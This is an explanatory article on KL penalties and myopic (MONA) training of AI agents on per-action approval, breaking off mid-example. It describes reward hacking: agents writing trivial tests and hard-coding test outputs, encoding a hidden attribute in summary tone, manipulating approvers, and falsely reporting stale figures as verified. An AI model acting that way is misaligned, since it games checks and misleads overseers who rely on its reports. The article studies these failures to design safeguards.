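# KL penalties toward a reference policy when an AI agent is trained on approval of single actions

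## Approval for single actions and the penalty for leaving a reference policy

Reinforcement learning scores an AI agent's behaviour and makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. The score is rarely a perfect measure of what the developers want, and with enough training an agent tends to find behaviour that scores well for the wrong reasons. A common defence is a KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty, which penalises the agent for departing from a reference policy, usually the same model before this training began. The agent then gives up its old behaviour only where the gain in score outweighs the penalty. Training an agent on approval of one action at a time removes one family of exploits but leaves another, which the penalty is meant to limit.

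Suppose, for example, that a language model solves small programming problems in two steps. It first reads a problem and writes ten test cases, then rereads the problem along with its tests and writes the code. Each step is one *action*, a complete output after which the environment responds. An action usually consists of many *tokens*, the word fragments that a language model produces one after another; in this task the limit is 4,096 per action. The *policy*, written $\pi$, is the model's rule for acting, and it assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to every possible action $a$ in a situation $s$. The whole sequence, from the problem to the finished code, is an *episode*. A *reward* is the number that an action receives, so this episode has two rewards, one for the tests and one for the code.

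### From the sum of rewards to a single reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximizes the present reward plus everything expected later. For action $i$ in an episode of $T$ actions, the quantity is

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\right],$$

where $\gamma$, at most 1, discounts rewards that lie further off. The sum on the right passes later rewards back to earlier actions. This gives reinforcement learning most of its power, and it also means that training reinforces easy tests if easy tests lead to high-scoring code.

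MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, drops that sum. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed the method at Google DeepMind with very capable future agents in mind, whose plans human overseers might be unable to follow. An agent that learns only from immediate rewards may never learn to lay groundwork, so they put a forecast in the place of the missing term:

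$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for the action and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to take actions whose benefits come later, but only if the overseer can foresee those benefits.

The training procedure changes only slightly. The developers run full episodes as usual, cut each one into single-action sub-episodes, add the forecast to the reward if the reward does not already include it, and apply the usual update, which raises the probability of actions that scored well.

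The overseer's forecast has to come from judgement rather than from observed outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues showed why with a second task, in which an agent must summarize a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan from the summary alone. When they replaced the overseer's forecast with the result a frozen model got by finishing the task, the agent learned to encode the nationality in the tone of its summary, and the frozen model's decisions varied with that tone. The two-step exploit returned even though the optimization was still myopic.

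Training on approval can make it hard for an agent to learn good actions that experts don't recognize. AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to experts before it turned out to be brilliant, and an agent that depended on their forecasts would have had trouble learning it. Such an agent can still do better than one that only imitates experts. If the forecast equals the value of letting some expert take over after the action, a perfectly optimized MONA policy does at least as well as that expert, measured by the task's own reward.

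In practice the immediate reward and the forecast are often given as one number, as in the language-model experiments. From here on, $r(s,a)$ is that number, called *approval*. The *approver* is the person, language model or learned scoring model that gives it.

### Tests that are too easy to pass

The programming task, from the same paper, gives an agent some influence over its own grading. The agent, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, already coded well, so the researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. A frozen copy of the same model graded the agent's tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but was not instructed to check whether they covered the problem. The reward for the code was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Both training methods used these rewards, with ten random seeds each,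 and differed only in that ordinary training passed the code's reward back to the tests, while MONA did not.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was exploiting the setup heavily. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each with the list 1 to 5 already in order, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. Later it settled on code that returned a constant. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher on the reward used in training, which is nearly true by definition because MONA does not maximize total reward, but the MONA agent did better on good-quality held-out tests.

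It is less obvious why the MONA agent did not write trivial tests. MONA removes the reason to prefer them, but they can still be correct, so the agent has no clear reason to avoid them. Filan (2025) put this objection to David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, in a podcast interview. Lindner answered that a model has no initial habit of writing only trivial tests and that myopic training would not push it towards one. He also suspected that the grader scored fuller tests higher despite its instructions, and thought this was probably the main reason. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. The experiment therefore shows that removing the backward flow of reward was enough with this grader and this starting model, but it is hard to say how much each contributed. The starting model also matters for the KL penalty, because when two actions earn equal approval, the habits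 of the reference policy decide between them.

### The incentive that remains

Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper gives a formal version of the argument. An agent has a "control incentive" over a quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. One checks for this incentive by drawing a causal diagram and looking for a path from the action, through the quantity, to a reward that counts in the objective. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through the present state, every later state, and all their rewards. Under MONA, the later rewards do not count, so the only control incentives are over the present state, its immediate reward and its approval.

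Farquhar and colleagues point out that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate the source of the approval, for instance by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. The theorem is also about the objective, not what a trained network ends up doing. If the first step of a long exploit happens to look good on its own, myopic training will reinforce it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues think such accidents are much less dangerous than a search for exploits, but they claim no guarantee.

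The distinction between multi-step and single-step reward hacking matters for the KL penalty. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. It is multi-step when the high return requires at least two steps together and neither is enough alone, as when an agent writes easy tests and then writes code that passes only easy tests. It is single-step when one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, and MONA does not prevent this kind.

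In the paper's example, from the same programming task, the agent can use its second move to write code that checks for each test input in turn and returns the expected output. Such code passes every test, however thorough, without solving the problem. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, describe an agent that sometimes did this in practice, writing a function with one large if-else statement covering the test cases. Lindner told Filan that it happened more under ordinary training than under MONA, but he could not explain why.

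The length penalty kept this exploit in check. At 0.002 per character, 500 characters of code cancel the whole reward for passing every test, and a long list of special cases quickly reaches that length. But the penalty worked because this exploit is long. It would not have stopped a short one, and sycophancy (telling users what they already believe) need not be any longer than an honest answer.

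The approval an action receives is the approval it deserves plus the *approver error*. An *exploit* is an action that earns high approval through this error, and MONA's objective does not distinguish between the two parts. The MONA paper argues that a single action offers fewer ways to fool an overseer than a chain of ten actions, and that developers can choose a step size small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. Both points seem right, but these measures only reduce the errors, and training will still push towards any that remain.

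### What the penalty computes

A length charge targets one known exploit. The KL penalty needs no such knowledge, since it charges for any change in behaviour. For a situation $s$, the KL divergence of the trained policy $\pi$ from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

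For each action, the KL divergence takes the logarithm of the trained policy's probability divided by the reference policy's. It then averages these logarithms, weighted by the trained policy's probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The result is zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if the trained policy sometimes takes an action to which the reference policy gives zero probability.

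Suppose the agent has only two actions when it comes to write the code: an honest solution, which the reference policy chooses 90 percent of the time, and hard-coded outputs, which it chooses 10 percent of the time. If training moves the policy to an even split, the divergence is

$$0.5\,\log\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\,\log\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 \text{ nats}.$$

KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. If we instead average using the reference policy's probabilities and invert the ratio, we get 0.368 nats for the same pair. The version in the penalty gives the most weight to the actions the trained policy takes most often, so it penalizes moving probability onto actions that the reference policy would rarely take.

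Calculating the divergence exactly would require summing over every possible computer program, which is infeasible, so developers estimate it. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on training language models after pretraining, describes the usual way, which is to sample outputs from the trained policy, compute the log-probability of each under both the trained and reference policies, and subtract.

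The penalized objective for one situation is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[r(s,a)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much approval is subtracted per nat of KL divergence from the reference policy. For example, suppose the honest solution earns an approval of 0.8, because it misses an edge case in one of the tests, and the hard-coded outputs earn 1.0.

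| Probability of hard-coding | Expected approval | KL divergence (nats) | Objective, β = 0.1 | Objective, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (reference) | 0.82 | 0 | 0.820 | 0.820 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.092 | 0.841 | 0.832 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.511 | 0.849 | 0.798 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.758 | 0.804 | 0.628 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.303 | 0.770 | 0.539 |

Without the penalty, the best policy would hard-code every time. With it, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales, so it hard-codes about 45 percent of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 23 percent at $\beta = 0.2$, compared with 10 percent for the reference policy. The penalty limits the shift towards the exploit, but it would limit a shift towards a real improvement equally if the approvals and reference probabilities were the same. Farquhar and colleagues object to KL penalties on similar grounds, arguing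 that distance from the reference policy has no direct connection to danger.

### The reference policy is not the previous policy

Clipping in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, resembles a KL penalty toward a reference policy but serves a different purpose. PPO improves a policy through many small updates, each using samples from the policy just before that update. It compares the new probability of each sampled action with the old one. Once their ratio passes a limit in the direction that increases reward, moving it further no longer improves the objective. Clipping thus ties each update to the previous version of the policy, which itself changes during training.

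With a clip range of 0.3, a single update can raise an action's probability by about 30 percent before the clip takes effect. An action that starts at 1 percent and rises by that much with each update reaches 86 percent after 17 updates, without the clip ever stopping it. A KL penalty toward a fixed reference would have grown throughout that rise. Clipping therefore does not replace the penalty as a safeguard against slow drift into an exploit.

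Some developers now constrain the policy to stay close only to recent policies. Lambert reports that several 2026 recipes for training agents have dropped the reference penalty, including those for the language models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. In his own recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version omitted it. He adds that verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result, are much less prone to over-optimization than learned reward models. An approver who judges actions by how promising they look is closer to a reward model than to a checking program, so the case for dropping the penalty applies poorly to training on such approval.

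The MONA experiments do not settle whether the penalty helps. For the language-model runs, Farquhar and colleagues report learning rates, a batch size and sampling settings, but no KL coefficient, and they withhold other training details as proprietary, so those runs may or may not have included a penalty. They also used PPO to train small networks in a gridworld, a toy puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes on a board, and released the code. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) lists the published notebook's key settings, which include a clip range of 0.3 and an entropy coefficient of 0.05 (a bonus for keeping the policy random), but no KL coefficient. A penalty would have done little for any networks trained from scratch, since an untrained network has no good behavior to preserve.

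### A single response as the one-action case

Most of the evidence on KL penalties comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method used to train chat assistants. People compare answers to a prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a KL penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this training. In the standard form, each episode ends after one answer.

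Formally, that is an episode with $T = 1$. The ordinary objective then has no later rewards to sum, so ordinary and myopic optimization are the same. The reward model's score, like an approver's, doesn't depend on what actually happens after the answer is given. Lindner told Filan that RLHF as currently practised is "kind of MONA already". The penalized objective above is the RLHF objective for one prompt, with the prompt as the situation and the answer as the action.

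Within a single action, findings from RLHF bear directly on how much approval an agent can gain for a given KL divergence in nats, and on how much of that approval is error. They bear much less on how actions combine, because RLHF prompts come from a fixed collection and the model's output doesn't affect which prompt comes next. An agent's first action helps determine the situation in which it takes its second, so a small early departure from the reference policy can lead to situations that policy would seldom have reached.

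## Reading the penalty as a Bayesian update of the reference policy

The rule from the hard-coding example, which multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales, has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating a belief on new evidence. Some researchers therefore interpret a KL-penalized agent as the reference policy updated on the approver's judgement, and expect its behaviour to be easier to predict than that of an agent that seeks approval by any means. The algebra is exact, but the interpretation holds only if approval works as evidence and training reaches the optimum.

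### The optimum for one situation

Take a single situation $s$, a positive $\beta$ and approval with some upper limit, and let the policy assign any probabilities at all to the actions. Define a candidate policy

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta},$$

where $Z(s)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the approval in terms of this candidate:

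$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\pi^*(a \mid s) - \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) + \beta\log Z(s).$$

The penalized objective averages $r(s,a) - \beta\log\pi(a \mid s) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$ over the trained policy's actions. After substitution, the two reference terms cancel and leave

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(s,a)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z(s) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

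On the right-hand side, $\beta\log Z(s)$ is the same for every policy. The last term is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and lowers the total for any other policy, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximizer, called the *KL-regularized optimum*.

The left side contains the divergence from the reference policy, which developers estimate and penalize. The right side contains the divergence from the optimum, which they never compute because $Z(s)$ sums over every possible action. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that the identity also ranks policies that fall short of the optimum, since a policy scores higher exactly when its divergence from $\pi^*$ is smaller. In the hard-coding example at $\beta = 0.1$, the best possible score is 0.849. A policy that hard-codes 90 percent of the time has a divergence of 0.45 nats from the optimum, so it scores $0.1 \times 0.45 = 0.045$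 lower, at 0.804.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) shows that the same proof works when a whole episode replaces the action, though updating on whole episodes differs from updating on each action.

### Three actions, one of them misleading

Suppose an agent can take a sound action, a misleading one or a poor one. The reference policy takes the sound action 70 percent of the time, the misleading one 2 percent and the poor one 28 percent. The approver gives them 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2, and the misleading action owes its lead to approver error. The formula then gives these optimal policies:

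| β | Sound | Misleading | Poor | Expected approval | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 70% | 2% | 28% | 0.49 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 81% | 4% | 15% | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 63% | 36% | 0.5% | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 8% | 92% | under 0.01% | 0.88 | 3.35 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.90 | 3.91 |

A mild update moves probability from the poor action to the sound one, as the developers want. As $\beta$ shrinks, an action gains probability only while its approval is above the policy's current average. The sound action's probability peaks at 85 percent near $\beta = 0.24$, where average approval reaches the sound action's own approval of 0.6. Below that $\beta$, probability moves from the sound action to the misleading one, while average approval keeps rising.

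The misleading action overtakes the sound one where their weights are equal:

$$0.70\,e^{0.6/\beta} = 0.02\,e^{0.9/\beta} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad e^{0.3/\beta} = 35 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \beta = \frac{0.3}{\ln 35} \approx 0.084.$$

In general, the threshold is the gap in approval divided by the logarithm of the ratio of reference probabilities. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derived the same rule and checked it on a toy problem. One high-reward output earned 0.75, and the other, which was rarer under the reference policy, earned 1.0. The rule predicted that the trained policy's preference would switch at about $\beta = 0.132$, and it switched between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$.

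The threshold is proportional to the approval gap but depends only logarithmically on how rare the misleading action is. Halving the gap in the three-action example halves the threshold, to 0.042. Making the misleading action 200 times rarer, so that the reference policy takes it once in 10,000 attempts, lowers the threshold only to 0.034. A low reference probability therefore protects less than it appears to, and an approver who makes smaller errors helps more.

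### Collapse without the penalty

With $\beta = 0$, there is no penalty for departing from the reference policy, so the optimal policy puts all probability on the highest-scoring action, or spreads it over several if they tie exactly. A lead of 0.001 has the same effect as a lead of 0.3. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this *distribution collapse* and cites experiments in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation in which models trained for reward alone became less fluent and more repetitive.

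Korbak and colleagues distinguish collapse from reward hacking. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the model explored every possible output, the optimum would be a model that produces only the single best text. This is plainly bad for a model meant to write varied prose, but less clearly bad for an agent, which has to choose one action anyway. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge a similar case for translation and summarization, but reply that a full distribution is still useful there, for example to show how uncertain the model is.

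The main danger in training an agent on approval is that the highest-scoring action may be one the approver misjudged. If the approver misjudges one action in a thousand and scores it above all the others, an agent trained without the KL penalty will always take that action in that situation.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' rule starts with a *prior*, the probability of each hypothesis before seeing the evidence. It multiplies each prior probability by a *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the results to get the *posterior*. Korbak and colleagues interpret the KL-regularized optimum as a posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the likelihood.

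The evidence is a yes-or-no event that Korbak and colleagues call optimality, which can be read here as the action passing the approver's test. Its probability given the action is $\exp(r/\beta)$. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, they assume that rewards are never positive. Subtracting 1 from approvals that lie between 0 and 1 meets this condition without changing the resulting policy, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are rescaled.

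At $\beta = 0.1$, the misleading action passes with probability $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, and the sound one with probability $e^{-4}$, or 0.018, so the evidence favours the misleading action by 20 to 1. The prior favours the sound action by 35 to 1. The posterior odds of the misleading action to the sound one are therefore 20 to 35, which corresponds to the 36 and 63 percent in the table.

Computing this posterior over every possible message or program is infeasible. *Variational inference* approximates it by choosing a family of distributions that is easy to work with and adjusting the parameters to get as close as possible to the posterior. In KL-penalized training, the family is the set of policies that the network can represent. The identity derived above shows that raising the objective brings the policy closer to the posterior. The objective divided by $\beta$ is also a lower bound on $\log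 Z(s)$, the log-probability of the evidence, and equals it when the policy equals the posterior.

It is also possible to sample from the posterior without training. A filter draws an action from the reference policy, keeps it with probability $\exp((r - 0.9)/\beta)$, and otherwise draws again. At $\beta = 0.1$ it keeps every misleading action, one sound action in 20 and one poor action in about 1,100. Of the actions it keeps, 36 percent are misleading. Korbak and colleagues present filtering and KL-penalized training as two ways to approximate the same kind of target. Filtering makes the effect of a small $\beta$ easy to see, because the filter rejects nearly every action that scores slightly below the top.

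Dymetman proves that if the approver gives only 1 or 0, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy conditioned on approval as $\beta$ approaches 0, so approved actions keep their relative probabilities. Without the penalty, this policy is no longer the unique optimum, because every policy that takes only approved actions scores the same, including one that repeats a single action forever.

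Korbak and colleagues conclude more broadly that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Reward maximization degenerates without the KL term, while Generative Distributional Control, a method that minimizes a divergence from a target distribution and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to those of KL-penalized training. They therefore attribute the success of KL-penalized training to the divergence. This is a reasonable account of why fine-tuned models stay fluent, but it doesn't change the effect of the approver's errors, because the posterior is the same policy as the one that best trades approval against the penalty, with the same share of misleading actions.

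### From the formula to a claim about trained agents

The argument that training performs a Bayesian update can be set out as follows.

1. The best policy under the penalized objective is the reference policy multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled.
2. Exponentiated approval may count as evidence about an action.
3. Training brings the policy to this optimum.
4. Therefore, training conditions the reference policy on the approver's evidence.

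Hubinger and co-authors use this argument in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They want to use pretrained language models as predictors, for instance to predict what human researchers would write if they had solved a problem in AI safety. Fine-tuning could make such a model more useful, but it could also turn the predictor into an agent that pursues reward, perhaps deceptively. They hope instead that RLHF leaves a predictive model that acts as if it had observed some condition, such as "the following text is helpful", and they call this possibility the *RLHF conditioning hypothesis*. If the result of Korbak and colleagues holds in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true. A large $\beta$ makes the update modest, while removing the penalty makes it infinitely strong, as though the approver's verdict were certainly true.

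Hubinger and co-authors also give a simpler reason for the penalty. Developers who ask for text that meets some criterion usually want an example of such text, not the text a judge would be most certain meets it. Pushing the judge's confidence as high as possible tends to produce adversarial text.

They consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. The first premise is a theorem if the policy can take any form, so any doubt must be about the other two premises or what the conclusion means.

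### Approval as evidence

For $\exp(r/\beta)$ to be a likelihood in the ordinary sense, $r/\beta$ must be a log-probability, up to an additive constant. In an example from Korbak and colleagues, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, so setting $\beta = 1$ gives the prior conditioned on inoffensive text. An approver's score is rarely a log-probability. If an approver gives one action 0.9 and another 0.6, training at $\beta = 0.1$ treats the scores as evidence favouring the first by 20 to 1, even though the approver made no such claim.

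As a fix, *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests asking a person for the probability that an output has some property and using the logarithm of the answer as the reward. If the three approvals were such probabilities and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy would take the sound action 85 percent of the time, the poor one 11 percent and the misleading one 3.6 percent. No action's share can grow to more than about 2.02 times its share under the reference policy, because no likelihood exceeds 1 and the reference policy's average approval is 0.494. The same judgements, used as raw scores at $\beta = 0.1$, gave the misleading action 36 percent.

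The repair works only while $\beta$ stays at 1. A developer who wants a stronger effect, say to get rid of the poor action, might lower it to 0.1. That raises every probability to the tenth power, as if ten independent approvers had given exactly the same answers, and the misleading action's share rises to 62 percent. Agreement among ten independent approvers would be good evidence, but this counts one approver's answer, including its error, ten times. The coefficient therefore sets how many times the approver's judgement counts, and Bayes' rule justifies counting it more than once only if there really are more independent judgements.

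When log-probabilities are unavailable, Hubinger and co-authors recommend at least bounding the reward, which limits the size of the update, though the limit can be loose. With approval between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the update can change the odds between two actions by a factor of up to about 22,000.

Developers often choose $\beta$ to produce the behaviour they want, whereas a Bayesian update starts from the evidence and derives the result. In Dymetman's example, valid outputs get a reward of 1 and all others get 0. Making 90 percent of outputs valid requires a $\beta$ of about 0.23 if 10 percent of the reference model's outputs are valid, and about 0.45 if half are. The strength of the "evidence" therefore depends on how good the reference model already was. Korbak and colleagues admit that their account offers little guidance on choosing such settings.

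Even with calibration, the update would condition on the approver approving the action, whereas developers want it to condition on the action deserving approval. Hubinger and co-authors give the example of a reward for images that people find beautiful. The resulting model might behave as though the world were more beautiful than its training data suggested, or it might have learned one rater's taste, or learned to predict a sycophant who wants that rater's approval. All of these can earn the same reward, so the reward leaves open which one the model has learned. By contrast, a reward of 1 when a cat is in the frame and 0 otherwise corresponds to a clear condition, at least if the detector can't be fooled.

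Korbak and colleagues say they did not address some limits of RLHF, including exploitable reward models and noise in the human judgements used to train them. Annotators agreed with one another 68 percent of the time in one study they cite and 72 percent in another. A Bayesian could represent such noise with a weaker likelihood, but the standard formula has no separate term for it.

The prior measures how often the model takes an action, so a reference probability of 0.70 shouldn't be read as a 70 percent belief that the action is right. If the model has a common bad habit, the prior favours that habit. The posterior is also a frequency rather than a considered belief about which action is best. It describes how often each kind of action would occur among the reference policy's actions that pass the filter.

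### Whether training reaches the posterior

Korbak and colleagues separate two ways this kind of training can fail. Developers can define the wrong target, through a poor reward or a badly chosen $\beta$, or they can fail to approximate the target they defined. The formula describes the target but not how closely training approximates it.

Training usually stops before it converges, and a half-trained policy need not match the optimum for any value of $\beta$. Hubinger and co-authors do not expect the formal result to hold when early stopping replaces the penalty, but they suspect the difference may not matter much in practice. Bai and colleagues reported in 2022 that expected reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF training, a pattern that Korbak and colleagues say their theory had not explained. For small departures from the reference policy, the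 optima for different values of $\beta$ also follow a square-root relation, but training may not pass through those optima.

The agent also learns from actions it samples, so it can't respond to approval for an action it never tries. Suppose the misleading action had a reference probability of one in a million. At $\beta = 0.02$ the optimal policy would still take it 82 percent of the time, but 100,000 samples from the reference policy would include it only about one time in ten. An agent trained on that many samples could look entirely safe even though its objective strongly favours the exploit. This apparent safety would come from the limited search and could disappear with a longer run.

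The network may also be unable to represent the posterior. Dymetman built a tiny case in which he could calculate everything exactly. A reference model writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. The trained policy's choice of last token depends only on the middle one, so it can't learn the rule in general, but it can learn to repeat one token. At $\beta = 0.2$, it put 97 percent of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it put 97 percent on just one of them. There are nine valid sequences, and the reference model conditioned on validity gives about half its probability to the six that the policy almost never produced.

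The same restricted family contained policies much closer to that conditioned model, but the penalized objective favored high validity over good coverage. Dymetman presents the lesson for large models as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. A modern language model can represent far more than this toy policy, but he cites proofs that no model that generates text token by token can match the conditioned distribution for some simple checks.

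### Collapse built into the objective

Fine-tuned models often produce the same few outputs, which researchers call *mode collapse*. Hubinger and co-authors took this as a sign that real training departs from the Bayesian limit, since a model that had merely conditioned its prior should still produce varied outputs. But GX-Chen and colleagues showed that under common settings the optimum itself is concentrated on one kind of output, so a collapsed model may have reached the optimum.

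Their reasoning starts from the ratio between any two actions at the optimum:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a_1 \mid s)}{\pi^*(a_2 \mid s)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_1 \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_2 \mid s)} + \frac{r(s,a_1) - r(s,a_2)}{\beta}.$$

If the reference policy takes two actions equally often, the ratio of their probabilities under the optimal policy grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. At $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better-rewarded action about $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other. If the rewards are equal, the two actions keep their reference ratio whatever the value of $\beta$, so a correct but unusual answer stays less probable than a correct and common one.

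This qualifies the claim by Korbak and colleagues that the penalty avoids collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the claim formally. If the reference policy gives every action some probability, the optimal policy does too, so it cannot be deterministic. That is true, but an action with a probability of $10^{-43}$ still meets this condition. Whether the penalty preserves useful variety depends on $\beta$, the differences in approval and the reference probabilities.

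Researchers still disagree about how much of the observed collapse comes from the target. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) attribute the collapse to the direction of the KL divergence that training implicitly minimizes. Minimizing in this direction tends to concentrate a model on some probable regions of the target and neglect others. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this tendency matters mainly when the policy is too restricted to fit the target, and that a flexible policy can match a varied target with either direction. Dymetman's toy model uses a restricted policy. The two explanations are compatible, since a model could have both a narrow target and a poor fit to it.

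An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that training causes some collapse beyond what the target implies. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and gave a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. Under the formula, the two answers should keep their original ratio. Across several values of $\beta$ and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the starting model favoured. The target can't explain a run that settles on 2, because with equal rewards the optimum never prefers the less common answer. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the researchers conclude that the objective induces collapse regardless of the optimization algorithm. That seems right about the target under the settings they describe,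 but the algorithm can still affect where a particular run ends.

GX-Chen and colleagues also propose a remedy, which raises the rewards of rare outputs that score above a quality threshold until the optimal policy produces all the good outputs equally often. The remedy increased variety in their experiments, including one on designing drug molecules. It could be harmful if the approver is fallible. In the three-action example, a threshold of 0.55 would count both the sound and the misleading action as good, and at $\beta = 0.5$ the misleading action's share would rise from 4 to 46 percent. The bias towards common behaviour hurts creative writing, but it is most of the reason to use the penalty as a safeguard against exploits.

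### Matching probabilities and the agent behind them

Even perfect training would not establish everything the conditioning hypothesis claims. The identity concerns the probabilities of actions in a given situation. It does not constrain how a network computes those probabilities or what it does in situations that training never covered. A predictor that imitates a helpful person and an agent that plans to win approval could assign the same probabilities throughout training and different ones in a new situation.

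Hubinger and co-authors describe two ways in which fine-tuning might produce the agent. In the first, a pretrained model already contains machinery for predicting people who pursue goals, and training on a narrow task could keep the part that searches for ways to reach a goal and discard the rest of the simulated person. In the second, the condition the model has to learn may be so complicated that a simple goal, plus the ability to work out what earns reward, is easier for a network to encode. They think a KL penalty or occasional returns to the pretraining task could help prevent the first, since the model would have to remain able to predict text in general.

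They treat the hypothesis as a claim about how the trained model generalizes, separate from how much reward it earns. Evidence for it would have to come from new situations or from inspecting the network, because a close match to $\pi^*$ on the training tasks would be consistent with the model being either a predictor or an agent.

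## Updating on each action or on the whole episode

For an agent that takes several actions, Bayes' rule could be used to update the probabilities of single actions or of whole episodes. Korbak and colleagues leave this open, since they write about complete sequences of text and don't model a changing situation. A "sequence" in their formula could be one tool call or everything the agent does in a task. The choice makes no difference for a chat assistant that answers once, but with several actions it leads to two different policies, even if the reference policy, the approvals and $\beta$ are the same.

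Updating each action on its own approval gives the *per-action posterior*. It applies the formula for one situation afresh wherever the agent finds itself. If $P_{\text{ref}}(\tau)$ is the probability of an episode $\tau$ when the reference policy acts, then

$$P_{\text{action}}(\tau) = P_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\prod_{i=1}^{T}\frac{e^{r(s_i,a_i)/\beta}}{Z(s_i)}.$$

Myopic training with a KL penalty aims at this policy. Updating the whole episode on its summed approval gives the *whole-episode posterior*, which rescales only once:

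$$P_{\text{episode}}(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{T} r(s_i,a_i)\right).$$

Full-horizon training with a KL penalty aims at this one, at least when the environment's responses are predictable.

The formulas differ only in what they divide by. The per-action posterior divides by $Z(s)$ in each situation, and $Z(s)$ is large where the reference policy can easily get high approval. Because of this division, reaching such a situation does not raise the probability of the earlier actions that led to it. The whole-episode posterior divides every episode by the same number, so an early action gains probability if it leads to a situation with high approval.

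### A setup action and an exploit

Suppose an agent reports a company's quarterly sales in two actions. The reference policy usually starts by opening the raw records, but 10 percent of the time it opens an old spreadsheet that nobody has checked. The approver gives both choices the same approval. After the raw records, any report earns 1. After the spreadsheet, the agent can present the old totals as freshly verified, and the reference policy does so 20 percent of the time. The approver can't tell and gives this report 5, while any other report earns 1. Opening the spreadsheet is the *setup action*, and the false claim is the exploit. Let $\beta = 1$. (On a 0-to-1 approval scale, a gap of 0.4 at $\beta = 0.1$ would have the same effect.)

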